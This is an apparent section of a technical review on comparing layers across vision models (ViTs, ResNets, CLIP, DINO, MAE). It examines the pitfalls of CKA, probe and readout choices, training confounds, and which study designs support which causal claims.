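Rotating all of a layer's states or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the CKA score. This lets CKA match layers across networks trained from different random starting weights, even though their channels come in different orders. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to make CKA invariant to every invertible linear map, because any score with that property gives the same result for all layers with at least as many dimensions as there are images.

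CKA can't predict whether the logit lens will work, because a rotation between two layers breaks the lens but leaves their CKA at 1.

### ViT and ResNet layers under CKA

Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare two ResNets (ResNet50x1 and ResNet152x2) with ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14. They also compared every pair of layers within a model, including steps inside the blocks such as normalisation. For each CKA score, they used 10,240 images in batches of 1,024 and averaged 20 repeats. Most of the models were trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images.

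Early and late layers were quite similar in the vision transformers (ViTs), with fairly uniform similarity throughout, while the ResNets split into distinct groups of early and late layers. The lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT, and the upper half resembled the next third. The last third of the ViT didn't resemble any part of the ResNet very closely. Raghu and colleagues think those layers mainly work on the class token, which a ResNet doesn't have.

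They attribute the uniformity to skip connections, which add the state entering each attention or MLP step to that step's output. They divided the length of the incoming state by the length of the update, and this ratio was much higher in ViTs than in ResNets. In the first half of the ViT, the class token mostly passed through unchanged while the patch tokens received large updates, and the pattern reversed in the second half.

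They then trained new ViTs without skip connections in one chosen block. Layers before that block had little similarity to layers after it, but accuracy fell by only 4% when the block was in the middle. The uniformity evidently depends on skip connections, and a ViT can classify almost as well without it. The logit lens would probably fail before the altered block, since no skip connection there helps keep the two halves in the same coordinates. Running the lens on these models would test nostalgebraist's explanation of why it works.

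Raghu and colleagues also trained probes on ten ImageNet images per class. Intermediate layers of the larger ViTs gave higher accuracy than those of the ResNets. Probes on single patch tokens did poorly in the late layers of a standard ViT but well in one with global average pooling. Vilas and colleagues found the opposite order when they applied class heads to patch tokens. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used models with different training data, and a head fitted to ImageNet is a different readout from a probe fitted to ten images per class.

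### How CKA can mislead

In the example with three images, doubling the second number in the wider layer lowers CKA from 0.8 to 0.32, but a linear readout that uses only the first number gives the same answers as before. CKA gives the most weight to whatever varies most, even though the network may not use it.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far this can go. Take two identical sets of states and move one image's state further and further away in the second set. CKA then approaches

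$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

for large $n$, where $\hat x$ is that image's original state and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the states vary. With 10,000 images, an effective dimension of 100 and an image of typical length, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 states are the same. Moving a whole group of images can also lower CKA sharply even if the same linear classifier still separates the groups with the same margin. Davari and colleagues could push the CKA of real networks up or down without substantially changing their behaviour.

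Unusual images can also inflate CKA scores, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of refinement. Large ResNets often contain long runs of layers with very high CKA. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these runs to a small group of images with very large activations. These images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10 and white backgrounds in a copy with different starting weights. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the runs in all three copies they examined, and in one copy leaving out 1% was enough.

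Width can also bias the similarity measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the ordinary CKA of two unrelated layers is above zero and grows with the ratio of width to number of images. They correct for this by shuffling the images in one layer many times and counting only similarity above the level that shuffling produces. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the bias depends on effective dimension rather than width. In its test on language models of different sizes, reducing every model to 128 dimensions hardly changed how CKA varied with size. Raghu and colleagues used an estimator designed to remove this bias, so width is unlikely to explain their results.

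According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a high linear CKA score guarantees that two other similarity measures are also high, but a low score doesn't guarantee that they are low. The low scores between early and late ResNet layers, and between the last third of the ViT and the ResNet, are therefore weak evidence of different content. Alain and Bengio's probe errors for ResNet-50 show more directly that its early and late layers differ in what a linear readout can extract.

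The high CKA scores across ViT layers are better evidence that something persists, but what persists could be a few dominant images or directions that matter little for classification. Removing the skip connections doesn't rule this out, because they would carry those directions too. Recomputing the scores without the most dominant images would help test this. The ratios of state to update and the probe results don't depend on CKA, so these objections don't apply to them.

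Model stitching tests more directly whether one layer can replace another. It trains a small map from a layer of one network to a layer of a second, runs the rest of the second network, and measures the result. The map can change the width, so one could stitch the second stage of ResNet-50 to a middle block of a ViT. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA and stitching can give considerably different measures of similarity when both use images chosen to have the same representation in the first network.

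## What comparisons between models can and cannot establish

Many layer-wise studies end with a conclusion about training. They usually find that the category becomes readable at an earlier layer in model A than in model B, and infer that A's objective or architecture makes a network form categories earlier. For example, Chen and colleagues find a "cat" feature three quarters of the way through a supervised transformer and conclude that supervised training develops abstract concepts early.

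If a readout first identifies a category at different layers in two models, this does not establish that each network forms the category at that layer. Nor does it establish that one difference between the models, usually taken to be the training objective, is the cause. Public models differ in many other ways, and the result can depend on the readout and on how we count layers.

### An example in which the order reverses

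A and B are invented supervised classifiers with 12 and 24 layers. The table gives the accuracy of the logit lens and of a linear probe at six relative depths. We count category as readable from the first layer where accuracy reaches 50%, which is in bold. No unlisted layer reaches 50% earlier.

| Relative depth | A: layer | A: lens (%) | A: probe (%) | B: layer | B: lens (%) | B: probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
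| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 6 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.33 | 4 | 2 | 35 | 8 | 1 | **55** |
| 0.50 | 6 | 10 | **55** | 12 | 3 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 9 | **55** | 75 | 18 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.92 | 11 | 76 | 80 | 22 | **60** | 82 |
| 1.00 | 12 | 80 | 82 | 24 | 80 | 82 |

Model A comes first with the logit lens, at a relative depth of 0.75 against 0.92 for model B, but second with the probe, at 0.50 against 0.33. If we count the probe results in layers instead, A is first again, at layer 6 against layer 8 for B.

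All these results are correct. A linear classifier can extract the class from model B a third of the way through, but B's states match its own head only near the end. Layer counts suit claims about how many processing steps a network needs, while relative depth suits claims about how it divides up its depth. Researchers should choose between layer count and relative depth, and select a readout, before looking at the curves.

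### What else can move a layer curve

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. A probe that always answered "different" would be 72.6% accurate.

| Encoder | Best accuracy (%) | Relative depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 1.00 |
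| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 0.13 |

The DINOv2-Large and CLIP encoders are the same size, so size doesn't explain the 0.13 difference between their peaks. But the peak moves by even more, 0.23, within the DINOv2 family. The supervised model's peak is much further away. MAE's peak means little, because its probe never does much better than guessing.

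Even the DINOv2 rows don't isolate the effect of size, because the models were trained differently. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* that Meta trained only the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models from scratch, and that the smaller ones used in the study were distilled from those. They tested whether encoders can tell a rotated object from its mirror image. On the easiest block figures, the Base and Large supervised models did best in early layers, while the Huge one did weakly at every depth. The layer-wise curve for supervised training would therefore have depended on which size was tested if the study had used only one.

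**Training data.** In the same study, rotated and mirrored text remained distinguishable in the final layers of CLIP and DINOv3 but not of DINOv2. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have similar objectives, but DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion. DINOv3 also has an extra loss term, so we can't attribute the difference to the data alone. If we compared only CLIP with DINOv2, we might wrongly conclude that an encoder must be trained on captions to keep text readable in its final layers.

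Fan, Tong and colleagues (*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter DINO model for different lengths on the same collection of images. As training increased from 2 to 8 billion images seen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.0% to 86.5%, but the segmentation score with a linear readout fell from 49.1 to 42.1. Depth estimation error rose from 0.380 to 0.491 with a readout from the last layer, but only from 0.339 to 0.376 with a readout that combined four layers. Much of the information lost from the last layer was probably still readable earlier in the network, so longer training can change which layer is best even when the objective and architecture stay the same.

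**Patch size.** A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 49 tokens with 32-pixel patches and 256 with 14-pixel patches. Each larger patch also covers more of the image before any attention takes place. The object-binding study by Li and colleagues resized the images so that every encoder received the same grid of patches. An encoder with 16-pixel patches needs a 256-pixel image to match the grid that DINOv2 gets from 224 pixels. Resizing removes one difference between the encoders, but some of them may then run at a different resolution from the one used in training.

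Relative depth usually leaves out the output head, although heads differ greatly in how much they compute. In a masked autoencoder with 24 encoder blocks, the last encoder layer has a relative depth of 1, or 0.75 if we also count the eight decoder blocks.

Choosing between the class token and averaged patches can reverse the ranking of two encoders, as in Wang and Zhang's bird results, but it doesn't always. Mason and colleagues found much lower accuracy with the class token, but the same general trends.

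**Normalisation.** Probes are often trained with a penalty on large weights. If one layer's feature values are ten times smaller than another's, the probe needs weights ten times larger to produce the same output, and the penalty can lower its score. Mason and colleagues and *Reading Between the Layers* avoid this by standardising each layer's features.

**Probe capacity.** A linear probe on a state of 1,536 numbers has twice as many weights as one on 768. The form of the probe matters as well. For the object-binding task, a linear probe adds a score for one patch to a score for the other. Suppose patches of one object have the value 1 and patches of another have −1. Pairs from the same object then add up to 2 or −2 and mixed pairs to 0, so no single threshold separates the two kinds. Multiplying the values gives 1 for pairs from the same object and −1 for mixed pairs. The study's quadratic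 probe can do this, because it computes

$$\sigma\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,y + b\big)$$

for patch states $x$ and $y$, where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. In DINOv2-Large, it beat the linear probe from the middle layers onwards. If another encoder stored the same relation in a form that suits a linear probe, the choice of probe could decide which encoder looks better.

### How closely recent comparisons match

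*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compares layers of iGPT, DINOv2, ConvNeXt and a supervised ViT. The table lists this study with four others that compare models layer by layer.

| Study | What matches | What differs besides the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, concept circuits | ViT-B/16 throughout | Training data and length |
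| Li and colleagues, object binding | ViT-L for all four objectives | Training data and length |
| Mason and colleagues | Three similar size classes | Training data, and distillation in the smaller DINO models |
| Mahaut and Baroni | Test images | Architecture, training data, and size (304 million to 1.36 billion parameters) |
| *Reading Between the Layers* | Source of the training images | Size, number of layers and training length |

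The CLIP encoder in *Reading Between the Layers* is smaller than the DINO and MAE encoders, and it also differs in depth and training data. The DINO and MAE encoders come from Fan and colleagues, have 40 layers, and were trained on 2 billion images. The CLIP encoder is a public MetaCLIP model with 32 layers. According to *Modeling Caption Diversity in Contrastive Vision-Language Pretraining* (2024), MetaCLIP was trained on 12.8 billion samples drawn from a collection of 2.5 billion, so CLIP had more than six times as many training examples. Fan and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter CLIP on the same 2 billion images as their DINO and MAE, which would have been a much closer match.

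The 7B DINO that connected photographs with printed words also trained for longer, so training length could matter to the paper's main result. The paper gives the size of the model's dataset as 8 billion images, but Fan and colleagues describe that number as images seen during training. The model went through the same 2 billion images about four times, so its advantage can't come from a larger collection. If longer training helped DINO, it may also account for part of CLIP's lead. Fan and colleagues also trained a 7B DINO that saw only 2 billion images, and testing that model would separate the effect of size from that of training length.

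### Ranking the designs

For a claim about training objectives, the common designs rank as follows, strongest first.

1. **Matched training.** Researchers train encoders with the same architecture and images but different objectives. A consistent difference between them is then good evidence about the objectives, at least for that size and dataset.
2. **One model before and after fine-tuning.** Both versions have the same architecture and starting weights, so the fine-tuning must have caused any change. But it usually brings new data and additional training along with the new objective. A second copy with the same additional data and training but the old objective would help isolate the objective. Even then, the result concerns a network that another objective has already shaped.
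3. **Public checkpoints.** These can differ in everything discussed above. They show that two particular networks differ, and the cause remains open.
4. **One model under one readout.** This design has no second objective to compare, so it can't support a claim about objectives at all.

The last design is the cleanest for a claim about a single network because every layer comes from the same training run, which removes most of the confounds. The remaining problem is that a readout may fit some layers better than others.

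### CLIP and DINO trained under the same conditions

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO under matched conditions to find out why CLIP usually works better in vision-language models. The original CLIP processed 12.8 billion images during training and the original DINO 384 million, so the usual comparison confounds the effect of captions with that of the amount of training.

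They trained a ViT-B/16 with each objective on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a collection of captioned web images. Both encoders had 20 epochs, the same optimiser and the same learning rate, and only CLIP received the captions. Linear probes then gave these accuracies:

| Test set | Original CLIP (%) | Original DINO (%) | Matched CLIP (%) | Matched DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
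| CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Flowers | 89.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| CUB birds | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |

CLIP leads by about 20 points on cars, and the lead is nearly the same between the public checkpoints as between the matched models, so the original CLIP's larger dataset doesn't seem to explain it. After matching, DINO is slightly ahead on ImageNet and flowers, where CLIP had led, while CLIP's lead on birds more than doubles. Comparing only the public checkpoints therefore gives a roughly correct result for cars, understates the difference for birds and puts the models in the wrong order for flowers.

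Liu and colleagues conclude that language supervision helps with fine-grained recognition. The flower result doesn't fit this conclusion, since telling flower species apart is also a fine-grained task. Captions may help mainly where people tend to write the specific name, as they often do for car models. Counting how often the class names appear in the training captions could test this.

They also looked for pairs of images whose similarity differed greatly between the two encoders. Pairs that were close only in CLIP tended to share an object type or written text, while pairs that were close only in DINO tended to share colours and style. When they connected each encoder to a language model, the CLIP version scored 47.5% on questions that require reading text and the DINO version scored 40.0%. The two versions scored within 0.3 points of each other on general questions, reasoning, and documents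 and charts.

Training CLIP and DINO with the same settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A learning rate of 0.001 may suit CLIP better than DINO, and 20 epochs may be enough for one but too few for the other. A dataset of 10 million images is also small by current standards, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The main results concern the finished encoders, but the pair would be well suited to a layer-wise study. Their ImageNet accuracies differ by only 0.6 points, so a difference between their layer curves would be hard to attribute to one encoder being better at recognising objects. Both use 16-pixel patches and have 12 layers, so matching layers by number is the same as matching them by relative depth.

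### Web-SSL and matched data at a larger scale

Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison with 2 billion web images. They trained DINO and CLIP models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and masked autoencoders with 1 to 5 billion. They call their self-supervised models Web-SSL. They tested each encoder by freezing it, connecting its last layer to the same language model, and averaging the results of 16 benchmarks with questions about images.

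| Parameters | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | – |

CLIP leads DINO by 3.3 points at the smallest size and trails by 0.9 at the largest. So even with matched images, a study at one size can't establish which objective is better in general. Which objective makes category readable at an earlier layer could also depend on size.

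The mix of images mattered even more for reading text. On benchmarks with text and charts, the 2B CLIP scored 36.1 and the 2B DINO 26.8. When Fan and colleagues trained that DINO only on the 1.3% of images that mainly show documents, charts and tables, its score rose to 40.4. Training still used 2 billion images in total, counting repeats, so each image appeared many times. Changing the selection of images therefore reversed a gap that had appeared to come from the lack of captions. Fan and colleagues don't report a CLIP trained on the same selection, so this result doesn't show that captions are useless.

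Liu and colleagues used the same settings for both objectives, while Fan and colleagues mostly followed each method's established recipe. They trained CLIP with batches of 32,768 images and DINO with batches of 3,072, so DINO received more than ten times as many weight updates over the same 2 billion images. Using established recipes gives each objective a better chance to perform well, but the comparison is then between whole recipes. The case for an effect of the objective would be much stronger if both approaches produced the same order of layer curves.

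### What a causal claim needs

The claim that self-distillation makes category readable earlier than contrastive training is about the effect of the objective, so to test it we have to train more than one network with each. Two networks with the same objective can differ just because they started from different random weights or saw the images in a different order. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, retraining a ResNet from different starting weights even changed which images dominated its similar layers.

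The number of training runs limits the strength of the evidence. Suppose we train three DINO and three CLIP encoders, and category becomes readable earlier in all three DINO encoders than in any of the CLIP ones. Six networks can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if the training objective had no effect, this result would occur by chance one time in 20. With five encoders of each type, it would occur one time in 252. Testing more images makes each encoder's curve more precise but doesn't add any networks. Similarly, the error bars of Mason and colleagues cover repeated fits of the classifier on the same encoders. The matched training by Liu and colleagues took three days on four GPUs, so repeating it with several seeds should be practical.

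The difference between models should also appear with more than one readout. A linear probe, nearest neighbours and an attentive probe fail in different ways, so if they agree, the result is less likely to depend on how one of them fits the states. If they disagree, the conclusion should be narrower, such as "linearly readable from the averaged patches at an earlier layer".

#### Interventions and compensation

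Whether a network uses the category information at a certain layer is a different causal question. Answering it requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, rather than comparisons of more networks. In the object-binding study, removing the "same object" signal from the activations lowered performance on downstream tasks, which suggests that the network uses that signal.

Removing a layer's contribution can understate its effect, because later layers may compensate. In a hypothetical network, layer 6 adds 6 to the score for "cat" and layer 10 adds 4, for a total of 10. When we remove layer 6's contribution, layer 10 adds 8 instead of 4, so the score falls only to 8. If we hold layer 10 at its usual output of 4, the score falls to 4, which shows the full direct effect of layer 6.

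Holding later layers fixed also stops them from using layer 6's output normally. If layer 6 matters mainly because layer 10 builds on it, this test misses its main role. It is therefore best to run the ablation both with later layers fixed and with them free to respond. A large gap between the results shows that later layers respond to the change, though that response can mix compensation with the loss of input they need.

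Compensation is a particular problem for comparisons between models. If another network has the same layer 6 but a layer 10 that always adds 4, the ordinary ablation lowers its score by 6 instead of 2. The two networks differ only in how they respond to the ablation, but we might conclude that the second depends on layer 6 three times as much. The same doubt applies to the ablation by Chen and colleagues, in which accuracy fell much further in CLIP than in DINO. DINO may rely less on the removed features, or its other features may be better at replacing them.

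Inserting the state from another image is a useful addition because it gives later layers wrong information instead of none. But those layers can still override it with information from other tokens, as *Lab Note* showed by swapping early class tokens. A convincing test would change the category information in all the tokens at the layer being tested.

### The case for broad comparisons

Comparing public checkpoints is a good way to find patterns that models share, but a poor way to explain why models differ. If very different networks share a pattern, then no feature that only some of them have is necessary for it. A matched study can't show this, because it deliberately holds most features constant.

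Mahaut and Baroni looked for such regularities by checking whether images that are neighbours in one layer are also neighbours in another. They take each image's nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and find its rank $r^B$ among the image's neighbours in layer $B$. For $N$ images, the information imbalance is

$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B \mid r^A = 1 \big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average. With 10,000 images and an average rank of 2,000, the imbalance is 0.4. Values near 0 mean that the neighbours agree, and unrelated layers score about 1. Unlike CKA, the measure can differ between the two directions, which shows whether one layer predicts the neighbours in the other better than the reverse.

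Early layers were generally most similar to early layers of other models, middle layers to middle layers, and late layers to late layers. This held between a convolutional network and transformers, between supervised and self-supervised models, and between models of very different sizes. Relative depth is therefore useful for comparing different architectures, not only two sizes of the same model. iGPT was the exception. All its layers resembled one another, and other models predicted them about equally well at any depth.

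The study also measured what share of an image's ten nearest neighbours resembled it in colour warmth, texture or edge density. In early layers, more than 48% did in every model, compared with 15.2% of random neighbours. The share fell considerably in the late layers of the supervised ViT and ConvNeXt but remained high in DINOv2 and iGPT. Since the two classifiers have different architectures, the fall doesn't require a transformer. It may come from training on class labels, but both classifiers also learned from ImageNet, so the data could also be the cause.

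A difference between models is more convincing when a known confound works against it. In the scrambled-image test by Li and colleagues, a masked autoencoder (MAE) trained on an ImageNet-sized dataset stayed more sensitive to an image's layout across its layers than a CLIP model trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. They argue that MAE is more effective at teaching this sensitivity, since it needed far less data. This argument holds if more data would not have harmed MAE. That isn't certain, since DINO's segmentation scores fell when Fan and colleagues trained it for longer.

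A single counterexample can also refute a general claim. Li and colleagues found that same-object information was much weaker in MAE than in the other encoders in the object-binding study, so the transformer architecture alone evidently doesn't guarantee a strong signal. They also concluded that specific training objectives produce the signal, but establishing that would require comparing encoders trained on the same data.

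### Which design supports which claim

The answers below assume that the study found the result in question and used the same readout throughout.

| Claim | One model, one readout | Before and after fine-tuning | Matched training | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe reads category better at layer 8 of this encoder than at layer 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Category becomes readable at a smaller relative depth in encoder A than in encoder B | No | Yes, for the two versions | Yes | Yes |
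| This fine-tuning made category readable at an earlier layer | No | Yes | No | No |
| One objective makes category readable earlier than another | No | No | Yes, with several seeds, for the sizes and data tested | No |
| The same pattern occurs in very different encoders | No | No | No | Yes, for the encoders tested |
| The encoder uses the category information at this layer | Only with an intervention | Only with an intervention | Only with an intervention | Only with an intervention |
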